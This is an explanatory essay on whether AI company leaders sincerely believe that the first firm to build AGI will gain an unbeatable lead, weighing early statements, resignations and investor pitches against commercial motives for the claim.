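# Do AI executives believe in a decisive AGI prize? Sincere conviction and strategic rhetoric

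## The claim of a decisive AGI prize and what it means to believe it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it. Some of their leaders have made the decisive-prize claim, which is that the first to succeed will gain a very large advantage that rivals cannot later overcome. These leaders stand to gain from the claim, because a company that might win such a prize can more easily raise money, hire people who want to work for the winner, and ask governments for help. Critics therefore ask whether executives believe the claim or make it for its effect. Whether they believe it is a separate question from whether it is true, since an executive could sincerely believe it and be wrong, or publicly make the claim while doubting it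 and turn out to be right.

### AGI and recursive self-improvement

People who talk about AGI do not agree on what it is. *The Myth of AGI* (2025), by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, both critics of the industry, collects several definitions. It cites OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft settled on a financial test, whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no short definition.

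This looseness makes sincerity harder to judge. At a September 2026 briefing on OpenAI's Astra model, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to the start of the AGI era. According to The Hornet's *Special Edition*, a newsletter for business readers, he also conceded that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then announced that AGI had arrived, a claim that Daily Pakistan's *'GPT Astra brings AI to Human Intelligence' as Nvidia Chief drops bombshell* describes as fiercely contested. People who define AGI by tests of reasoning can honestly agree with Huang, while others can honestly say it is a long way off because they require competence in complex and unfamiliar practical settings.

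Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, so that progress speeds itself up. This term also has a strict and a loose sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, but people still chose which problems were worth working on. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published a month before Anthropic's piece, used the term more loosely for AI that helps speed up AI research. By Anthropic's account, the loose kind already exists, but arguments for a decisive prize usually depend on something close to the strict kind.

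### Nearness, value and a lasting lead

The decisive-prize claim has three parts: AGI is near, AGI is enormously valuable, and the first to reach it keeps the lead.

Executives have predicted when AGI will arrive. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gathered forecasts pointing to 2026 or 2027 at Anthropic, before 2029 at OpenAI, 2029 at Nvidia and 2030 at Google DeepMind. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang wrote that AI was approaching superintelligence and would probably outperform the best people in almost every field, according to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026). Wang's prediction is about the nearness and value of AI in general, and it would hold whichever company came first.

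Stix and colleagues argue that the leading AI company's advantage could last. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour. A company whose systems could do their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and the leading company would then be best able to extend its lead. It could also keep its strongest systems for internal use, so that competitors could not benefit from them. The advantage, they write, could be "insurmountable for tailgating competitors". They also cite an older economic argument that does not depend on AGI. When the first copy of a product is expensive and later copies are cheap, a leader can capture a large market quickly. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query costs a few cents.

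The argument from automated research does not show that a lead would be permanent. A rival that is six months behind and goes through the same acceleration remains six months behind. The difference in ability widens, because more happens in each half-year, but the rival still reaches every level that the leader reached. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to use those six months to do something the rival cannot undo, such as buying up the available chips or locking in customers. Someone can therefore expect recursive self-improvement and still doubt that anyone would keep the prize.

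Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has taken almost exactly this position. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he found it hard to imagine the industry without trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. He treated 2028 as the slow end of the plausible range for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AGI-level systems. Yet he did not expect a monopoly, because he thought monopolies like Facebook's come from network effects, whereas very high entry costs produce a small group of firms, as in cloud computing. He expected "three, maybe four" firms in AI, with profits neither zero nor astronomical. He added that if AI models can produce AI models, that ability might spread through the whole economy and leave no company with a protected position. Stix and colleagues also start from AI that does AI research, but they conclude that it produces a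 runaway leader.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also doubts that any company will gain a lasting lead. Asked about a winner-take-all market in models in Patel's *Satya Nadella*, an interview from February 2025, he said "I just don't see it". He argued that corporate buyers insist on several suppliers, open-source models limit what closed ones can charge, and governments would intervene if the technology proved as powerful as people claim. But he also dismissed companies' announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real test, so he does not clearly accept that AGI is near. He would change his mind about the lead if a single dominant model were in use everywhere, took in all the data and learned continuously. That would be "game, set, match", he said in remarks that Windows Central quotes. Otherwise, he said, a company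 that has done all the hard work is "one copy away from being commoditized". Microsoft rents computing power to many AI developers, so it benefits from a market with several winners, just as a model developer benefits from a story in which it wins outright.

### A specimen: the 2023 Anthropic investor deck

The best-known written version of the claim comes from a pitch deck that Anthropic prepared for a 2023 funding round. TechCrunch obtained the deck, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reproduces the two key sentences. One reads: "These models could begin to automate large portions of the economy." The other begins "We believe that companies that train the best 2025/26 models" and ends "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A "cycle" here probably means a round of training that produces a new generation of models.

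At the time, Anthropic had raised half of the $300 million it was seeking at a valuation of $4.1 billion. It hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend a billion dollars developing a model, provisionally called "Claude-next", that would be ten times as powerful as any then in existence.

Anthropic's deck states the three parts of the claim with very different degrees of confidence. For the lasting lead, Anthropic used "will" and applied the claim to "anyone", without exceptions. For value, it wrote only "could begin to". It implied nearness by attaching a date to the decisive models, and neither sentence contains the term AGI. Anthropic was thus most confident about the lasting lead, which Amodei and Nadella later rejected in its single-winner form.

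It is less clear that the deck contradicts what Amodei told Patel three years later. Anthropic wrote "companies", in the plural. If "anyone" covers only firms outside the leading group, the sentence describes a few companies protected by high barriers to entry, which is close to his comparison with cloud computing. If it covers every competitor, including OpenAI, the sentence is much nearer to the full decisive-prize claim. Prospective investors had reason to favour the stronger reading. The two sentences also don't explain what would create the lead. The billion-dollar model suggests the cost of entry, but Anthropic also described that model as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", which suggests feedback from using AI in AI research.

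The phrase "we believe" in a deck ascribes a belief to a company, and companies do not have beliefs in the way that people do. Whether the sentence was sincere depends on what the people who wrote and approved it believed, and they may have disagreed with one another.

### Belief by degrees

Hardly anyone is certain about such a forecast, so asking whether an executive believes it, yes or no, will usually get a misleading answer. It is better to compare the probability that a statement conveys to its audience with the probability that the speaker privately assigns to it. The speaker is sincere when the two roughly match. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this comparison easier by giving a number. He told Axios that he saw at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, and he was sincere if he would give a friend about the same figure.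 Most executives say "will", "could" or "we believe", so listeners have to guess what probability they mean.

An executive might privately give the decisive-prize claim a 10% chance of being true but speak as if it had a 90% chance. Those are odds of 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. An honest person would need evidence 81 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false to move from the first to the second.

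An executive can believe that AGI is near and valuable yet doubt that the first to reach it will keep the lead. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that AGI is near, a 95% chance that it is enormously valuable if so, and a 15% chance that the first to reach it keeps the lead if both of those hold. Multiplying these gives about a 10% chance of a decisive prize. She can speak with real conviction about AGI's nearness and value, and her listeners may assume she is just as sure that the lead will last.

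Several different faults can produce the gap between 10% and 90%, and they are not equally bad.

If she says "the first to build AGI will never be caught", she is lying, because she thinks the statement is probably false and wants her audience to accept it. If she privately thought it 60% likely to be true, she would be exaggerating, because she would believe the claim on balance but overstate her confidence. The border between lying and exaggerating is not sharp, but it lies roughly where the speaker begins to think the claim more likely false than true.

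She could also mislead her audience without saying anything false. She might explain how automated research could compound a lead and mention the sums that rivals are spending, but leave out the reasons for her own estimate of 10%. The audience would still come away with an estimate of about 90%. Such selective emphasis is the hardest of these faults to prove, because the evidence consists of what she left out.

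An executive may also have no private estimate of how likely the prize is. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from the person who does not care whether what he says is true. An executive of the second kind talks about a decisive prize because investors respond to it, and has never considered the odds. If pressed for a number, he might say 10%, but he would be guessing on the spot, and his answer would tell an outsider little about what he had in mind on stage.

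In motivated belief, the executive really does think the claim is 90% likely to be true, though she would have thought it 10% likely if she had had no stake in it. She counts as sincere because she states the same probability in public that she holds in private. But her confidence is poor evidence for the claim, because her interests helped produce it.

### Four audiences

Investors have the most direct stake in the answer. Suppose an investor values the prize at $1 trillion and gives a company a one-in-five chance of reaching AGI first. If the decisive-prize claim is 90% likely to be true, that chance is worth $180 billion; if it is 10% likely, the chance is worth $20 billion. Much of an AI company's valuation may therefore depend on how literally investors take its executives. Some observers are already skeptical of what AI companies say. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François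 Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet wrote in October 2026 that many people saw as marketing the alarming incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed before their expected share sales.

Recruits have their careers at stake, and often pay in the form of shares. Some join because they think a single company will shape what follows AGI and want to influence it from inside. That reason weakens considerably if the company's leaders privately expect there to be four similar firms. Belief can also lead people to leave. Daily Pakistan reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 over what he called a dangerous race towards self-improving superintelligence.

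Lawmakers hear a version of the claim in which countries compete for the prize. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argued that an advantage in computing power compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself", and that tighter export controls, together with action against the copying of American models, might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also cautioned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and a conclusive victory, so its position is much milder than the decisive-prize claim. Legislators who act on such arguments give up some trade or oversight. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI helped to motivate the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. A legislator who knew that the speaker privately gave the claim a 10% chance of being true might still support export controls, but would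 have less reason to waive safety rules for speed.

The public has no shares to sell and no vote on what the companies build. If executives believe the claim, they are knowingly competing for more power than any private firm has held, and people have grounds to demand a say in it. If they do not, they are asking the public to accept risk and expense based on a sales pitch.

Observers explain the claim in four ways. Some think that executives mean what they say, and that many of them entered the field because they expected a decisive prize. Others think that executives make the claim because it attracts capital and staff. A third group thinks that executives aim the claim at governments, from which the companies want favourable rules and protection from competitors. A fourth thinks that executives do believe the claim, but came to believe it partly because it is in their interest.

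## The view that executives mean what they say

People who take the executives at their word argue that several founders of today's AI companies are unlikely to have invented their belief in AGI as a sales pitch, because they talked about it when the subject made researchers look foolish and attracted little money. They add that employees with less at stake expect much the same future, and that some outside observers have considered the cynical explanation and rejected it.

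### Statements from before the money

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has the longest record. He defended a doctoral thesis on a theoretical model of optimal AI in June 2008, according to his university's notice, *Machine Super Intelligence* (USI, 2008). Legg (2009) reviewed his own forecasts in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of 7 December. For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to be more precise, he kept 2025 as the most likely year, arrived at an average of 2028, and gave a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036.

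In the comments under the post, one reader objected that such a narrow range was hard to justify when other experts disagreed, and said the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum disagreed strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," which would be an odd response if he were trying to sell the forecast. He also said that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank".

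Legg's forecast has hardly moved since. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gave the same odds for the same year in an interview long after Google had bought his company. "Minimal AGI" means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which may be an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2009. Even so, if he had been adjusting his forecasts to suit investors, he would probably have changed the date at some point.

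Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and runs it, also committed himself early. In an August 2010 interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, he said he had turned in 2005 from the narrow AI in his video games to the problem of AGI. He took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience because he felt it "would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". Also in August 2010, he gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco whose title, listed in *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), included "a new approach to AGI". A magazine profile reposted by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes him stalling on stage just before he said "AGI", as though he had only then realised that he was announcing his ambition.

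The pause is weak evidence, because a journalist who knew how the story turned out chose to describe it. The summit was also one of the few places where a speaker could win admirers by talking about AGI, and Hassabis was starting a company that year. His years of study are better evidence, because someone who only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to spend years on a neuroscience doctorate. However, the claim that he did the doctorate because of AGI comes from Hassabis himself.

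Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a later and weaker example. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected Altman's early statements in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024). In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said in public that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", but that meanwhile "there'll be great companies". He had no AI company to promote in February, but by June he was already helping to set one up.

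Big Technology (2025), drawing on more than two dozen interviews with Dario Amodei and people around him, recounts how he left academic biology for AI in 2014. Companies were already investing heavily in the field. Google had just bought DeepMind, and Baidu, the Chinese search company that hired him, had given its AI chief a $100 million budget. Amodei's motive appears to have been medical. His father died in 2006 of an illness that became largely curable within four years, and Amodei came to think that biology was too complex for human researchers alone. This explains why he would believe AI to be enormously valuable, but it has no bearing on whether one company would keep that value.

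The early record makes it very hard to argue that Legg or Hassabis adopted a belief in AGI for money. It is weaker evidence of how they became so sure, since anyone who founded an AGI company in 2010 was bound to be unusually confident.

### Employees, defectors and outside judges

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight. It also warned that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Most signatories do not run a company or raise money from investors, and a slowdown could delay the products that give their shares value.

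However, executives signed the letter as well. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* names Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Employees may find it easy to sign a letter that their boss has signed, so the letter is good evidence that concern about fast progress is widespread inside the companies, but weaker evidence that each signatory reached that view independently.

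The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the AI industry in September 2026. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had quit after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he had some financial interest in people believing that AI is powerful.

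Coxon also reported what executives say in private. In his resignation thread, quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, they understate their beliefs in public, whereas critics accuse them of exaggerating. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him within a day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade, and his admission that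 Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Some people suspected a stunt because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, takes up White House adviser David Sacks's argument. The Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and professional campaigners spread his thread within minutes. Coxon produced no hidden document, and when a reporter asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet." These details suggest that somebody planned the publicity, but not that Coxon misreported what his colleagues believe.

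State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) concedes that talk of doom had long been easy and useful for Anthropic, but doubts that the company staged this episode. It argues, rightly it seems, that banks preparing a share sale want their client to keep quiet and would hardly have arranged for its head of alignment science to announce that it had no plan.

Anthropic's opponents also provide useful evidence, because they have no reason to flatter it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes more than 100 people, including Coxon, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler and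 the protesters think Anthropic is dangerous because the technology it is building could really work. They would have much less reason to object if they thought its leaders were merely promoting a product.

The Economist, a more distant observer, reached a similar judgement in a 2026 article that Mint republished. The article discussed Anthropic's call that June for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. It said that Anthropic's leaders "seem sincere" because they had worried about uncontrolled AI for years, though it noted that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up. This informed impression rests mostly on the early record, so it should not count as separate evidence.

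### Lovely's argument

Lovely disputes the broader accusation that the technology industry invented the story of AI doom to promote its products or put off regulation. He reasons that if the story served the industry, the heads of the biggest technology companies would be telling it. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current head of a giant technology company who explicitly said that AI might end humanity.

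The others mostly dismissed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called it overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has perhaps gained most from the AI boom, compared AI to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Obsolete cites, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 partly to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

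Lovely also points out that Altman and Amodei began to sound more cheerful as their companies grew, when a sales pitch should have been most useful. He attributes the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, and thinks what the founders said a decade earlier is closer to what they believed. An employee at one of the leading companies, who had discussed the danger with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", told him that the concern was usually genuine.

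Lovely's argument works well against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it does not rule out a narrower one. Apple and Amazon already had enormous revenue and reputations to protect. A start-up that expected to lose money for years had more use for a story of extreme danger and reward, and could drop the danger once it had raised the money. The anonymous employee's account is more direct evidence of belief, but it is one person's word. Both that account and the contrast with the technology giants concern extinction, which a company can warn about without suggesting that AGI will bring its investors a decisive prize.

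### Whether an informed person could hold the claim

If the decisive-prize claim were absurd, well-informed executives who repeated it would look dishonest. How reasonable the claim is therefore gives some evidence of whether they believe it, but not proof.

The best evidence for this view is that AI has begun to do AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company said that people still supervise this work, so it falls well short of an AI that builds its successor unaided. It also said that it used its own models to rate Claude's contribution, so the figure is not independent. But even if the true share is half as large, the growth within six months is striking.

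A small experiment described in The Economist's article shows what such work looks like. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who now works for Anthropic, had spent months reducing the time needed to train a small chatbot to just over two hours. He then handed the job to an AI agent, which cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes in a week. The agent chose better starting values and noticed things Karpathy had missed, but it used no new ideas.

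However, the lead in AI has changed so often that executives have good reason to doubt the next one will be permanent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a capabilities index, and it found that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. It also estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about four months.

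Believers reply that these leads were short because people were doing the research, and they expect leads to compound once AI does it. Mint quotes a report from Georgetown University's Centre for Security and Emerging Technology that describes a scenario in which AI makes AI research ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as productive. If progress sped up in the same proportion, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of today's progress at the first stage and more than 33 years at the second. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a less extreme argument at Harvard in November 2024, saying that a lead of even a few months could bring "a very, very profound advantage".

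That reply explains why past leads may be a poor guide. Epoch's index also covers models that outsiders can test, so it could miss a company that kept its best system private. But the rival would still be only four months behind, which gives the leader little time to shut it out when the scarcest input is physical. According to The Economist's article, access to computing power is the most important limit on self-improvement, because each new generation of models still needs more of it. A leader with better software would have to wait for chips and power stations, as its rivals would. If a shortage of chips made one company's lead permanent, the winner might be whoever already owned the most chips rather than whoever reached AGI first.

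An informed person can therefore believe that a decisive prize is possible, and perhaps give it a substantial probability. The claim that the leader "will" be too far ahead to catch, which Anthropic made in its 2023 pitch deck, is much harder to justify from public evidence. An executive who makes that claim may have seen private results that support it, may be overconfident, or may not mean it.

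The reply also makes the claim hard to test in advance, because if no lead counts until self-improvement begins, years of close competition are not evidence against it. A believer could make it testable by predicting that leads will lengthen as AI does more of the research. Epoch's median of seven weeks is not enough to test that prediction, because it does not show whether recent stays at the top have been longer than earlier ones.

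### Belief in AGI without belief in the prize

Most of this testimony concerns whether AGI is near, valuable and dangerous. Very little of it addresses whether the first company to build AGI would keep its lead, which is the part of the executives' claim that most needs supporting testimony.

Legg's early statements are a good example. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports a talk that Legg gave to about 50 people in London that October. He expected many research groups to be working on brain-like AGI by the early 2020s, some of them with access to the most powerful supercomputers. He worried that nobody would know how to make the result safe, and he did not single out a winner. In the 2011 interview, he said that self-improvement after human-level AI could be very fast or impossible, and that "we just don't know". Altman predicted more than one great company.

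Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives a longer text of Coxon's thread in Turkish. In it, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well but were racing to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays his interview with the Wall Street Journal, in which he said that many colleagues in the industry now talk of "crunchtime" and "endgame".

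People who think the executives are sincere can reasonably argue that someone who builds AI despite thinking it has a 10% chance of killing everyone must think it matters enormously who gets there first. But it could matter for reasons other than a lasting lead. If a careless company would lose control of the first superintelligence, a careful one has reason to get there first even if it expects its lead to last only seven weeks. The race shows that people at Anthropic fear what a rival might do with AGI, but they could still expect several companies to share the profits.

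Amodei gives another reason for staying in front. In October 2026 he replied to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI who had criticised Anthropic's conduct. In the reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic wants to raise industry standards by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better for a company "at the frontier". This strategy needs other strong companies to influence, so it fits his forecast of three or four surviving firms better than it fits a single permanent winner. Calvin had also complained about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which sounds more like a belief that only the leader counts. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that better.

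The early statements and the resignations strongly support the sincerity of the first two parts of the claim, but offer almost no support for the sincerity of the third. The OpenAI founders' private emails, in which they discussed who might end up controlling AGI, are more directly relevant to that third part.

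## The view that the claim is made to raise money and hire

Critics who take the commercial view focus on how the story that one company will win everything helps AI companies raise money and hire. These companies need enormous sums long before their products can pay for them, and they compete for a small number of researchers. Some of these critics think that executives do not mean what they say. Others think the executives' sincerity makes little difference, because the story attracts money and staff either way.

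### How the claim becomes a valuation

An investor who buys shares is paying for the profits she expects the company to make. If those profits depend on winning a race, she can estimate what winning would be worth today and multiply that by her estimate of the company's chance of winning.

Suppose, for illustration, that being the only winner of the race to AGI is worth $20 trillion today. An investor who gives a company a 1% chance of winning should value it at $200 billion. If its chief executive persuades her that the chance is 5%, she should value it at $1 trillion. The company could then raise $10 billion by selling 1% of itself instead of 5%.

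If competitors catch up and cut the winner's profit, so that coming first is worth $2 trillion, the same rise from 1% to 5% adds only $80 billion, a tenth of the earlier gain. Most of the earlier gain therefore depended on the winner-take-all part of the claim. Nearness also matters in this example, but less. If investors want a return of 15% a year, a prize ten years further off is worth about a quarter as much today.

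A strong company can be very valuable without a decisive prize. If four companies survive and each is worth $2 trillion, an investor who gives a company a 40% chance of being among them should value it at $800 billion. The decisive-prize claim helps companies that are unlikely to win more, because it makes even a small chance of winning worth a great deal. It also hurts any company that investors expect to lose, so an executive who makes the claim has to add that his company is ahead or could be. Anthropic's 2023 investor deck was a pitch of this kind.

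### AGI in place of a business model

In the spring of 2019, at an event for the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. He replied, "We have no idea." OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no plans to get any. It had made investors what he called a soft promise that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said he understood why, but "it is what I actually believe is gonna happen".

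OpenAI had recently changed its structure so that it could take investors' money. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI capped its first investors' profits at 100 times what they put in, with the rest going to the OpenAI non-profit. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, so investors could also infer from it how large a prize the company had in mind.

Altman's answer is some evidence that he believed AGI would be enormously valuable, because a cautious salesman would have made up a plan to license software. But the answer was also a good pitch to investors who were used to backing companies with no profits. Altman did not mention that the return would also depend on how many competitors had AGI. If three did, they could ask their own systems the same question, and competition might remove much of the return.

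The technology journalist Brian Merchant opens *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, with this exchange. The institute is a research organisation critical of the technology industry. Merchant thinks Altman answered honestly, but he criticises OpenAI for using AGI as a substitute for a business model, at a time when low interest rates had led investors to accept grand stories from companies such as Uber and WeWork. Once OpenAI had products to sell, he argues, the same story appealed to managers who hoped a very powerful system would cut their labour costs.

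Merchant also finds that OpenAI tended to use the term when it needed money. It put AGI at the centre of its charter in April 2018, shortly after Elon Musk left the board, and in the headline of its July 2019 announcement that Microsoft was investing $1 billion. But according to Merchant's own chronology, the two companies did not mention AGI when they announced a $10 billion deal in January 2023.

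In a 2024 statement, published during its dispute with Musk, OpenAI said that its leaders had tried in early 2017 to work out how much computing power AGI would need, and had concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. If so, their belief in AGI led them to seek money, whereas Merchant suspects that they talked about AGI in order to raise it. Talk of AGI and fundraising would occur together in either case, so the timing in 2018 and 2019 cannot show which explanation is right.

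Altman kept justifying spending this way as the sums grew. Fortune (2024) reported that he told Stanford students he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, provided it could pay its bills, because "we're making AGI". In a 2025 blog post quoted by PC Gamer, he wrote that the value of rising intelligence was "super-exponential" and that he therefore saw no reason for rapidly growing investment to stop soon. Both arguments, like his 2019 answer, are about how valuable AGI would be, and neither requires OpenAI to be the only winner.

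In 2025 the AI Now Institute took the criticism further, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a technology that might solve almost any problem can be used to justify almost any downside. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who defended the energy use of data centres by saying that AI was more likely than human cooperation to solve climate change. The institute argues that the promise of AGI sustains investment in chips and data centres, which favours the few companies that already control them. This explains why those companies would welcome belief in AGI, but it doesn't show whether their leaders believe in it.

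The argument about a missing business model is also weaker now. When Merchant wrote, OpenAI was reporting annualised revenue of $3.4 billion. Anthropic alone took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*, and had an operating margin of 8% in the second quarter. Yet The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* puts the company's spending commitments at more than $500 billion, which is over eleven years of revenue at that pace. Anthropic's investors must still expect very fast growth, but not necessarily a single winner, since several companies could grow quickly in a market expanding this fast.

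### Promises that are hard to check

Most hype fades when a product arrives and disappoints people, but *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that talk of AGI can avoid this. It defines "deep hype" as long-term overpromising about transforming civilisation, with so much uncertainty that nobody can check the promises now. People disagree about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. If one forecast fails, its author can change the date or the definition and keep the promise. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that venture capitalists encourage founders to overpromise, because a vision of the distant future attracts investment before there are profits to examine.

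He is right that vagueness protects a speaker from being caught out. But an honest person talking about an unfinished technology would often be vague too, and some of the promises were specific. Anthropic's deck named the models of 2025 and 2026 as the decisive ones, so its readers knew when to check the claim.

Belsunces Gonçalves also claims that predicted dates for AGI often reflect funding cycles. He lists forecasts by Shane Legg, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, but does not compare them with when their companies raised money. Four people may give different dates because they disagree, and Legg's forecast has barely changed since 2009. To support the claim, Belsunces Gonçalves would need to follow one executive's forecasts through several funding rounds.

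Academic researchers made a blunter accusation in March 2025, when the news agency AFP asked them about predictions that AGI was near. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt as saying that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He mocked executives for presenting AI as so dangerous that only they could be trusted to run it, which would leave everyone else dependent on them.

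Barfield compares this with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey shows that executives were more optimistic than most of the academics who answered, but not that they were pretending. It was also conducted well before the systems of 2026, and it covered technical methods but did not cover whether the first company to build AGI would keep its lead.

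Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, offered Barfield a simpler explanation for the disagreement. Researchers who think current methods are very powerful are more likely to join the companies betting on them, while doubters stay in universities. If so, company leaders would tend to be unusually confident even if they were all honest. This accounts well for sincere optimism about when AGI will arrive, but less well for confidence in a lasting lead, because a researcher who expected several companies to succeed would have just as much reason to join one.

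### Hiring believers

OpenAI's founders had to attract researchers whom Google and Facebook could pay more. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), Altman recalled that "the pitch was just come build AGI". He thought the pitch worked because the idea was heretical. He said it put off 99% of people and left the talented and original ones, who would not have been excited by another photo-sharing app.

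*Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) describes how Altman recruited Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman sought him out at a conference in 2014, spoke to him in a hallway, and later discussed the idea further over dinner. Altman said other people were afraid to talk to him at the time because he wanted to start an AGI project. He was recalling this a decade later, and the account flatters him, but it suggests that the pitch put some people off when he first made it.

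In a November 2015 email that Merchant quotes, Musk proposed one version of the project's launch announcement for the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us", and a longer, more technical version for recruits. The email shows that Musk was thinking about publicity, but not that he doubted the mission, since people who sincerely believe in a project also tailor their announcements.

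The claim can make pay in shares more attractive. Suppose a company offers a researcher shares worth $1 million at today's valuation. If she expects the company to become five times as valuable, she will value the shares at about $5 million, and a competitor that pays in cash will struggle to match the offer. A researcher who expects competition among several similar companies to erode their profits will value the same shares at much less. An executive who persuades recruits that his company may win a decisive prize can therefore hire them with less cash.

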